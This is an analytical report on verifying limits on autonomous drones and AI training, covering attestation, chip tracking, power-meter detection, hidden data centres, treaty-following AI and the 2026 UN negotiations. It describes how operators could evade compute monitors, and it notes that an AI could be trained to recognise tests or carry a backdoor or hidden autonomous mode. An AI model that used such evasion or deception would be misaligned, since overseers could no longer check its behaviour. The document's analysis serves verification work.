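Lueck recommends chip inspection as a first check but calls it blunt, because small drones may be able to run AI on ordinary processors. He describes ALPHA, a program that impressed an experienced American fighter pilot in simulated air combat while running on a $35 computer. Recognising a truck in a camera picture may need more processing power than flying in a simulator, so chip inspections could still be useful. But the example suggests that any limit on processing power would have to be low, and that inspectors would have to revise it as software became more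 efficient.

A strict limit on chips would also forbid lawful uses. Piloted drones use the same processors to navigate through jamming and follow targets that operators have marked. In Ukraine, such guidance has raised hit rates severalfold, so neither A nor B would readily give it up.

### Attestation of installed software

All these inspections show a drone's state only on the day of the visit. To detect later changes, Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors compute a hash of the approved software, as Gubrud and Altmann propose for recordings of attacks. Inspectors would compute the hash again at the next visit, and a different result would show that A had changed the software.

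Attestation would let country B check the software on country A's drone without visiting. B sends the drone a new random number. A protected chip in the drone computes a hash of the installed software, combines it with B's number, and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. B checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Because the number is new each time, A can't replay an old answer.

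*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a protocol in which a drone checks its own software against a known good version. Such protocols protect an honest owner from hackers, but in arms control the owner, A, is the suspected cheat and can keep the chip in a laboratory for months. A might extract the chip's key, or add a second processor that flies the drone while the approved one responds to B's checks. B would therefore need tamper-proof seals and occasional physical inspections.

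Attestation also can't show that the approved software was harmless. If that software contained a dormant autonomous mode or a backdoor, it would still pass every check.

Mittelsteadt also proposes monitoring the faint electromagnetic signals that electronics emit while running. A sensor trained on the drone's normal pattern would report any departure from it. In one American study, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers also alter the signals. If the sensor on each of A's 500 drones raised a false alarm once every 100 days, B would receive an average of five a day.

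Even correct alarms could be dangerous. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an ordinary update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alarm and lead other states to assume a violation. As an alternative, they mention storing the permitted code in memory that nobody can rewrite. To change the code, a state would then have to replace a chip in every drone, which would take longer and might break a seal, but lawful updates would be just as slow.

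Alarms reveal little about A's code, but radio reports from the drones could reveal their locations, so A would want to stop the reports in a war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is mainly about chips in data centres, but suggests that similar devices might work in drones. It identifies the same weakness: a state could stop the verification at any time. The arrangement might still be stable if both states wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other withdrew.

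How much inspections help B depends on whether they give it enough time to respond. If A needs 100 minutes to reprogram its 500 drones and B checks them every half-hour, B will learn of the change at least 70 minutes before the last drone is ready. That is enough time for B to alert its crews but not to strengthen its air defences, which takes three months.

A and B could gain more time by combining attestation with a physical limit. Lueck notes that arms control has sometimes slowed the use of missiles by requiring states to store the warheads separately. If A had to keep its drones' explosives three days' drive away, new software alone would not make the drones ready to attack, and B's satellites might see the lorries carrying the explosives. But A's piloted drones would be equally slow to respond to an attack by someone else, so A might refuse. Even if A agreed, three days' warning would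 be enough only if B already had most of the air defences it needed.

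## Technical studies of checking limits on AI development

A state can copy a drone's software in seconds and leave no trace, but training one of the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, months of work and a great deal of electricity. Some researchers therefore propose verifying limits on AI development by counting the chips and monitoring what they do.

### Why researchers would count chips

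*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies the chip industry depends on. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A and B could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre that uses it.

Electricity and algorithms are harder to track. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has many other uses and that a stored algorithm takes up very little space.

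Chips already in use are a bigger problem than new ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the data centres it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total, and its search covered only large, visible sites.

### Checking one limit on training

Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that limit training a model to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Suppose A and B agree on a limit of 10²⁵, each of A's chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40 per cent of this capacity. A forbidden run then takes about 290,000 chip-days, which is 10,000 chips for 29 days or 1,000 chips for 290 days.

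A begins by declaring 10,000 chips at one data centre. B compares this with the manufacturers' sales records. If the manufacturers sold A 12,000 chips, B asks where the other 2,000 are. The comparison would miss chips that A had bought through front companies.

Inspectors then visit the site, count the chips, check their serial numbers and install tamper-proof cameras. They would notice if A had moved 3,000 chips elsewhere, but they could not tell by looking at a chip whether it was being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

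A also keeps a log of every job its chips run, including the code and data. B adds up the chip-days in the log and compares the total with readings from power meters or other sensors. If the log shows 4,000 chips idle in March but the meters show them working at full power, the log is false. B's estimate can be fairly rough, because a forbidden run would use almost a third of the centre's chip-days over three months. If A had 100,000 chips, the same run would use only about 3 per cent and might be too small to distinguish from measurement error. The comparison would also miss a forbidden run that A had logged as customer service.

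To catch false entries, B picks parts of the log at random and re-runs them on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have secured. If the log records that a model answered certain questions on 12 March, that model should give the same answers again. Like the zero-knowledge tests for warheads, the check is meant to show B whether A's claim is true without revealing A's secrets. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

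Re-running a calculation can give slightly different results each time, so B may have to accept approximate matches, and A could exploit that tolerance. A might also submit data it designed to pass the check. B can't re-run work that A never logged or did at a site it never declared.

### How much power meters can detect

B can attach a power meter to a cable without trusting A's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how much secret work A could hide from such a meter. The energy an operation uses depends on the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and even their values, all of which A controls. A can therefore do its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saves for secret work.

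Suppose A declares 60 units of work on a machine that can do 100, and that an honest operator might use anything from 1.0 to 1.4 joules per unit. B has to accept any reading up to 84 joules. If A does the declared work for 60 joules, and secret work costs 0.8 joules per unit, A can hide

(1.4 − 1.0) × 60 / 0.8 = 30 units.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the power reading alone could not rule out secret work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because secret work may use a less precise number format, which the chip processes faster. This is an upper bound, but a schedule designed to evade detection by the meter could hide at least 41 per cent. The bound fell to 5.9 per cent under the tightest restrictions on the operator, with B also able to re-run the declared work.

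If that last figure applied to A's 10,000 chips, A could hide at most about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than half the limit. In a year it could hide almost twice the limit, enough to finish a forbidden run. With 100,000 chips, it could hide enough to reach the limit in about 20 days.

B could look for the rhythm of training instead of measuring the total work. About once a second, the chips switch from heavy calculation to exchanging their results, and the power they draw drops. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. From five minutes of readings, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so this rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest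 data centre.

The program caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the best disguise the team found, given a full day of readings and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. The disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle. Small-scale training with this disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result, so A would need a much larger hidden run.

These detection rates come from simulated power readings. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues cite two studies that used data from real chips and identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. In one, accuracy on the hardest workloads fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the operator disguised them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements from a real chip, an Nvidia H200.

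### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide B's task into four questions: whether A's log is accurate, whether the work in it complies with the treaty, whether A's known data centres are doing any unlogged work, and whether A has hidden data centres. If A cheats, it will exploit whichever question B is worst at answering, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and B could in principle use any one of them to answer all four questions.

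| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip signs a record of the code and data it used. | Researchers have often broken such features, and flaws in hardware are hard to repair. |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips, and B compares it with the log. | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware around the chips. |
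| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power or heat, and B re-runs part of the logged work. | The estimates are imprecise. |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially to inspectors. | A may involve only a few loyal people. |
| Interviews | Employees contradict the log or one another. | Some people lie convincingly. |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal secret work. | Outsiders can't easily check the findings. |

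Taps and sensors help if A has tampered with its chips, because suppliers that B trusts can build these devices. They can also be fitted to older chips that lack security features. Chips that sign their own records could provide the precision that sensors lack. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, and they make the technical layers harder to defeat. A would need engineers to alter chips or fake readings, and any of those engineers might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

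If each of the six layers independently had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But several layers can fail together. A hidden data centre full of old chips would have no taps, no sensors and perhaps no useful security features. B would have to rely on sales records, the whistleblower programme and interviews, and a small, loyal staff could defeat the last two.

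The six layers are more a research plan than a description of working equipment. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals still depend on mechanisms that do not exist in a reliable enough form, including chips that measure their own compute and cryptographic proof that training complied with the rules.

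Network taps are an example of the gap between a design and a working device. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute hashes of all the data passing through and send B only the hashes, which B could later use to check the data A produced. Optical splitters would show A what B was receiving, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The gateway could not stop a forbidden run, but would make it harder for A to send the results out unnoticed. The team estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

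### Physical access instead of new technology

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They are most convincing about locating chips. Servers in known places might verify a future chip's location by timing its replies, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

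Access can also help inspectors find out what the chips are computing, though this is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. With the chips in their example, one isolated group would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. Cameras would have to show that A didn't rewire the building afterwards, and new training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit.

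As a last resort, inspectors could confirm that A had switched off its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think shutdown would remain reliable even if every other check left doubts. A shutdown would also stop all of A's lawful work on those chips, and few governments would accept that unless they thought the danger was extreme.

The data centres that B wants to enter may also hold A's military plans and its companies' most valuable models, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. Better technology is meant to ease this trade-off. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that governments badly want an agreement, say that most of the mechanisms they review need years of research. They think one type of secure processor, which could be added to existing chips, might take less than two years to design and test.

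### Lessons from nuclear inspections

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the work on the six layers, looked for lessons in nuclear arms control. Baker found no known major failures by the strongest nuclear verification systems, but all of them had followed weaker ones. The IAEA's inspectors once concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq's near success in building a bomb then persuaded governments to strengthen the inspections.

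Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI and giving it powers that governments can extend quickly when they have the political will. He also wants engineers to develop secure, affordable ways of inspecting chips before anyone needs them. He doubts that secrecy about the location of data centres would prevent a treaty, since the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

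The good record of nuclear verification is weaker evidence than it seems, because the strongest systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and a successful secret violation would not appear in the record.

AI chips also differ from nuclear material in ways that make B's task harder. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare, give off radiation, and are the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, whereas factories make millions of AI chips, which give off no distinctive signal. An inspector who finds an undeclared store of highly enriched uranium already has strong evidence of a violation, but one who finds 5,000 chips still has to learn what they have been used for. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays about the same from year to year, while programmers keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability. Finally, A can copy a model as often as it likes, which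 it can't do with uranium.

### Hidden data centres and better algorithms

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 advanced chips if their owners don't try to hide them. A site of this size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

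A hidden site with 100 chips would need almost eight years to break A and B's limit, so it is not an urgent danger. A site with 1,000 chips would need less than ten months, and satellites might well miss it. Ten such sites working together could finish in about a month if their connections didn't slow them down. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips worldwide may be unaccounted for, and even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if a state actively hid them. B's best chance is to track new chips before they reach a hidden site, but that would not catch chips A has already hidden.

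A might also build data centers under water. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could do this on the scale needed to train the largest models. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have experience with such construction, so B's spies would know where to look for informants.

More efficient algorithms make every hidden site more dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, then after three years 1,000 chips could do in 36 days what once took them 290, and 100 chips could do it in about a year. A and B could lower their limit in response, but they would then have to find much smaller sites among many more ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

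Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't keep a capability out of reach forever. They propose monitoring the most advanced models so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the capabilities spread. Restricting chip production or research into better algorithms could gain more time, but would have major drawbacks.

### Copied models and small military systems

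A doesn't need a forbidden training run if it already has the model. It could steal the model, download a published one or keep a copy of one it trained before the treaty. Adapting the model for military use might take much less compute than training it. One treaty proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison separately limits such additional training to 10²³ operations. A hundred of A's chips could reach that limit in 29 days, inside a container that satellites could not distinguish from any other.

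Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, inside a closely monitored data centre. If the weights filled a terabyte and the cables out of the building could carry only 100 kilobytes a second, sending them would take almost four months. An employee could still carry them out on a disk, so the data centre would also need guards and searches. These measures would not help with a model that had already leaked.

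The drones covered by A and B's treaty may not need a large model. Suppose a program that recognises vehicles takes 10¹⁹ operations to train. This is a millionth of the limit, and one of A's chips could do it in seven hours. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months, and acknowledge that small models may be enough for narrow military purposes. Monitoring data centres could therefore help B if it fears that A will gain a decisive lead in AI, but B would learn almost nothing from it about whether A's drones choose their own targets.

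### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

A could also build AI systems that refuse orders to violate A's agreements. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi call this "treaty-following AI". *Mind The Gap* (2026) quotes their definition, under which such a system would generally obey its users but refuse actions that breach a particular treaty. Before acting, it would consider whether its plan raised a treaty issue, decide whether the plan was lawful, and then proceed or refuse.

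Suppose an officer orders the AI system that maintains A's drones to install an autonomous mode on all 500. The system checks the order against the ban and refuses. If A's later governments could not remove this behaviour, it would bind them in a way a promise cannot, easing the commitment problem.

B would still have to verify that the system behaves this way. It could test the system with forbidden orders, but A might have trained it to recognise tests or given it a backdoor. B would also need to confirm, perhaps through attestation, that A was using the tested version. And A could keep another system that obeyed every order, or have its technicians load the forbidden software themselves.

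Even a system that sincerely tried to follow the treaty could reach the wrong decision. A's officers might tell it that the drones were only for a simulation, or that B had already withdrawn from the treaty. The terms might also be ambiguous. The superpowers never agreed on what made a missile "heavy" under SALT I, and an AI system trained on A's interpretation of a similar clause would allow what B considered a violation. *Mind The Gap* questions whether such systems can weigh legal issues and reach a decision as the proposal assumes.

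Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably make current AI systems refuse to violate international agreements, but that doing the same for much more capable systems may be extremely difficult. Baker and colleagues consider a related idea, in which AI systems that work as engineers would have to refuse to help with violations and report them. They note that people could remove this behaviour or never build it in, though those people might then become whistleblowers. If none of them talked, B could discover this only by checking which models A's chips were running.

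## What governments have accepted and refused

Even a well-designed inspection is useless if a government won't let the inspectors in. Real governments have had several chances to accept limits on autonomous weapons and AI, and their choices suggest what A and B might agree to.

Speeches at negotiations are imperfect evidence of what governments want. A government may demand more than it needs so that it can concede something later, or support a treaty because it expects another state to block it. It may also propose inspections that it later finds it can't accept at home, as the United States did before the INF Treaty. A government that refuses new rules because it wants a weapon may prefer to say that existing law is good enough. A position is therefore better evidence when it requires the government to give something up.

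### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began holding expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014. They set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 and endorsed its guiding principles in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

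The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that Russia objected to the presence of observers in November 2023, and the parties had to hold their whole annual meeting informally. The group's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* says that some states have also prevented debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. A state can use such methods to delay a treaty without arguing against it.

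Support for negotiations still grew. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

### The elements agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. Its elements include human control, accountability and a definition of autonomous weapons.

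An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what such elements could mean in practice. Commanders would limit what types of target a weapon could attack, how long and over what area it could operate, and how many attacks it could make. States would make sure they could switch the weapon off in time or that it could disable itself. They would also test it in realistic conditions and train its operators.

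The draft left each state to check its own compliance. Before fielding a weapon, a state would conduct a legal review to decide whether international law prohibited its use. It would also need an effective internal system to investigate and report incidents that might have broken the law. The draft encouraged states to share their review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It did not require them to declare their weapons, admit inspectors or report to an international body.

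Under these rules, A's own lawyers would review its drones and its own officers would investigate any unlawful strike, and B might never learn the results.

The final text seems to go no further, judging by the chair's summary of it the following week. But according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of that meeting, France's delegate, speaking through an interpreter, listed "verification measures" among the text's contents. The delegate may have meant the national legal reviews, or the interpreter or the software may have made a mistake.

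The group left out some provisions that would have mattered to B. Under the December draft, states were not to manufacture or stockpile weapons they could not use lawfully, and in September the chair dropped a paragraph on manufacturing, among others. The draft also required a new review whenever a state significantly changed how a weapon selected its targets. France and the United States said afterwards that the group had not settled how states should review modified weapons. A software update that makes A's piloted drones autonomous might be such a modification.

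Brazil also complained that the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, which it said every earlier version had included. The December draft does not use those words either, though it requires commanders to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. Mexico also wanted stronger rules on traceability. If states had been required to trace each strike back to a human decision, they might have kept records of the kind Gubrud and Altmann propose, even if no outsider could demand to see them.

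### The October vote and the November compromise

In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. Anews reports that 163 states supported it, according to the ICRC. The committee's resolution a year earlier had asked the convention's parties only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

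The vote shows that the idea is popular, but it is weaker evidence of what each state would accept, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind anyone. Suppose B's trust in A is 0.3 and A votes in favour. A peaceful A would do so with probability 0.95, and a hostile A that expected Russia to block any treaty might do so with probability 0.8, so B's trust should rise only to about 0.34.

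The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties compromised only after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, giving the expert group two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains.

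The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the existing convention. States that could not agree to discuss their compliance with that convention are unlikely to accept inspectors under a new agreement soon.

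### Arguments over a binding treaty

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing international law fully covers these weapons. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and said that the weapons had big advantages and could reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to prevent. It accepted that humans should control them, but wanted each state to decide how. That would make it hard for one state to accuse another of having too little control.

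The United States also opposed binding rules in November. Its delegate had told the September meeting that the group needed several years, and perhaps specialist subgroups, to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and to keep up with the technology. These are reasons to negotiate slowly, but not to reject binding rules. The delegate also proposed a confidence-building measure in which states would voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons. B might learn something about A's procedures from such an exchange, but A would choose what to reveal.

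Israel also opposed binding commitments. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology or hindering legitimate research. China welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but did not say at the meeting whether the outcome should be binding.

Just before the report was adopted, the delegate of Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, said that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey also said that human control need not mean constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding treaty.

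Nearly 100 states wanted a treaty. Austria argued that the technology was advancing too fast for further delay and that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. New Zealand wanted lasting common standards. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners warned of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. The UN human rights office feared that weapons designed to target people would reach armed groups and criminals, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

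Most of these arguments concern civilians and would justify a treaty even without A, but B needs A in particular to join. Singapore raised part of this problem in September, when it said that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states with significant capabilities in these weapons.

### The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the wording and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). This was the first step of its kind between the two countries, but it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

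The statement gave neither side a way to check the other. To confirm that a person controls every launch, an inspector would have to study the communications, software and procedures that connect a leader to the missiles. An enemy could use the same knowledge to cut that connection, so the transparency-security trade-off is very severe.

Both governments could make the promise because it required them to give up very little. Few leaders would want a computer to start a nuclear war without them, so each side had its own reason to keep the promise even if the other broke it. The promise is therefore weak evidence of either side's intentions towards the other. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president could make that decision personally but base it on a false alarm from an AI warning system.

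Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration on nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but it was no more binding. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the three leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, among other subjects.

In his separate meeting with Trump that day, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. He used broader wording than the Lima statement but named no weapon or system that anyone could check. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Earlier that day, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist"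 efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

China and the United States held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the plan included regular talks and a channel for AI incidents, and that the next exchange was due by November.

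The Shenzhen meeting added little. The Chinese account included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but the two leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. Press reports of the meeting mention no rules on what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report one.

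An incident channel can still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose one of A's drones hits a border post, and B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an attack has begun and an 80 per cent chance that the drone has malfunctioned. After a malfunction, A would call within ten minutes with probability 0.9. If it were attacking, it might make the same call to keep B off guard with probability 0.3. A call then lowers B's estimate of the chance of an attack to

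(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08.

If A doesn't call, B's estimate rises to about 64 per cent. A telephone call is easy to make, so it would be stronger evidence if A also grounded its other drones.

Over several years, B could also use a channel to learn whether A is candid. If an AI agent from A broke into the computers of a power company in B, the company might discover the intrusion itself, and B could then see whether A reported it. If A routinely reported embarrassing accidents promptly, its later explanations would be more believable.

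Notification does not verify a limit, because the reporting state chooses what to report. If it reports four incidents in a year, the other state can't tell whether there were four or forty. A state is also least likely to report a deliberate violation. New START's notifications were more useful because inspectors could check them at the bases. The US-China channel has no inspectors and no agreed limit to check.

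A government may keep quiet even about accidents, because a rival that learned of an AI system's failure would know that the system is unreliable and perhaps how to make it fail again. Each side may therefore report mainly the incidents it expects the other to discover anyway.

### Secrecy or a wish for the weapons

Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will reject inspections that expose too much but may accept limits that rivals can monitor safely. Turkey's refusal to share source code or training data fits this prediction. So does the December draft's exception for national security and commercial secrets, which limited even a voluntary exchange. Vaynman and Volpe predicted that attempts to limit military AI would fail, and so far they have been right.

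Russia and the United States may have opposed a binding treaty simply because they want the weapons, or at least want to keep the option of having them. Fear of inspectors cannot directly explain their opposition, because they refused to commit even to a treaty without inspectors, which would have exposed none of their secrets. Russia told the other parties that the weapons had big advantages, and its forces have apparently used one in Zaporizhzhia. The American case is less clear, since the United States accepted the agreed elements and said it wanted to continue the work.

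The trade-off may have influenced them indirectly. A state that would obey a ban might reject it because rivals could cheat undetected. This would be a respectable reason to refuse, but neither Russia nor the United States gave it in September.

Competition is probably the bigger obstacle to limits on AI development. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. A government trying to preserve a lead has little reason to accept a common limit, even one it could verify perfectly. Xi's calls for coordination are weak evidence of restraint, since a limit might hold back the United States more than China.

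States sometimes accept limits on weapons they want. The great powers did so with battleships in the 1920s, and the superpowers with missiles in the 1970s, under limits that each could check without exposing much. The expert group could test whether states would do the same with autonomous weapons by proposing a limit that rivals can monitor from outside, such as a cap on the number of drones flying near a border. If Russia and the United States accepted it, secrecy would seem to be a large part of the problem, but a refusal would suggest that they want the weapons more than they fear inspection. The group has until 2028 to make such a proposal, though any of the 128 parties could block it.
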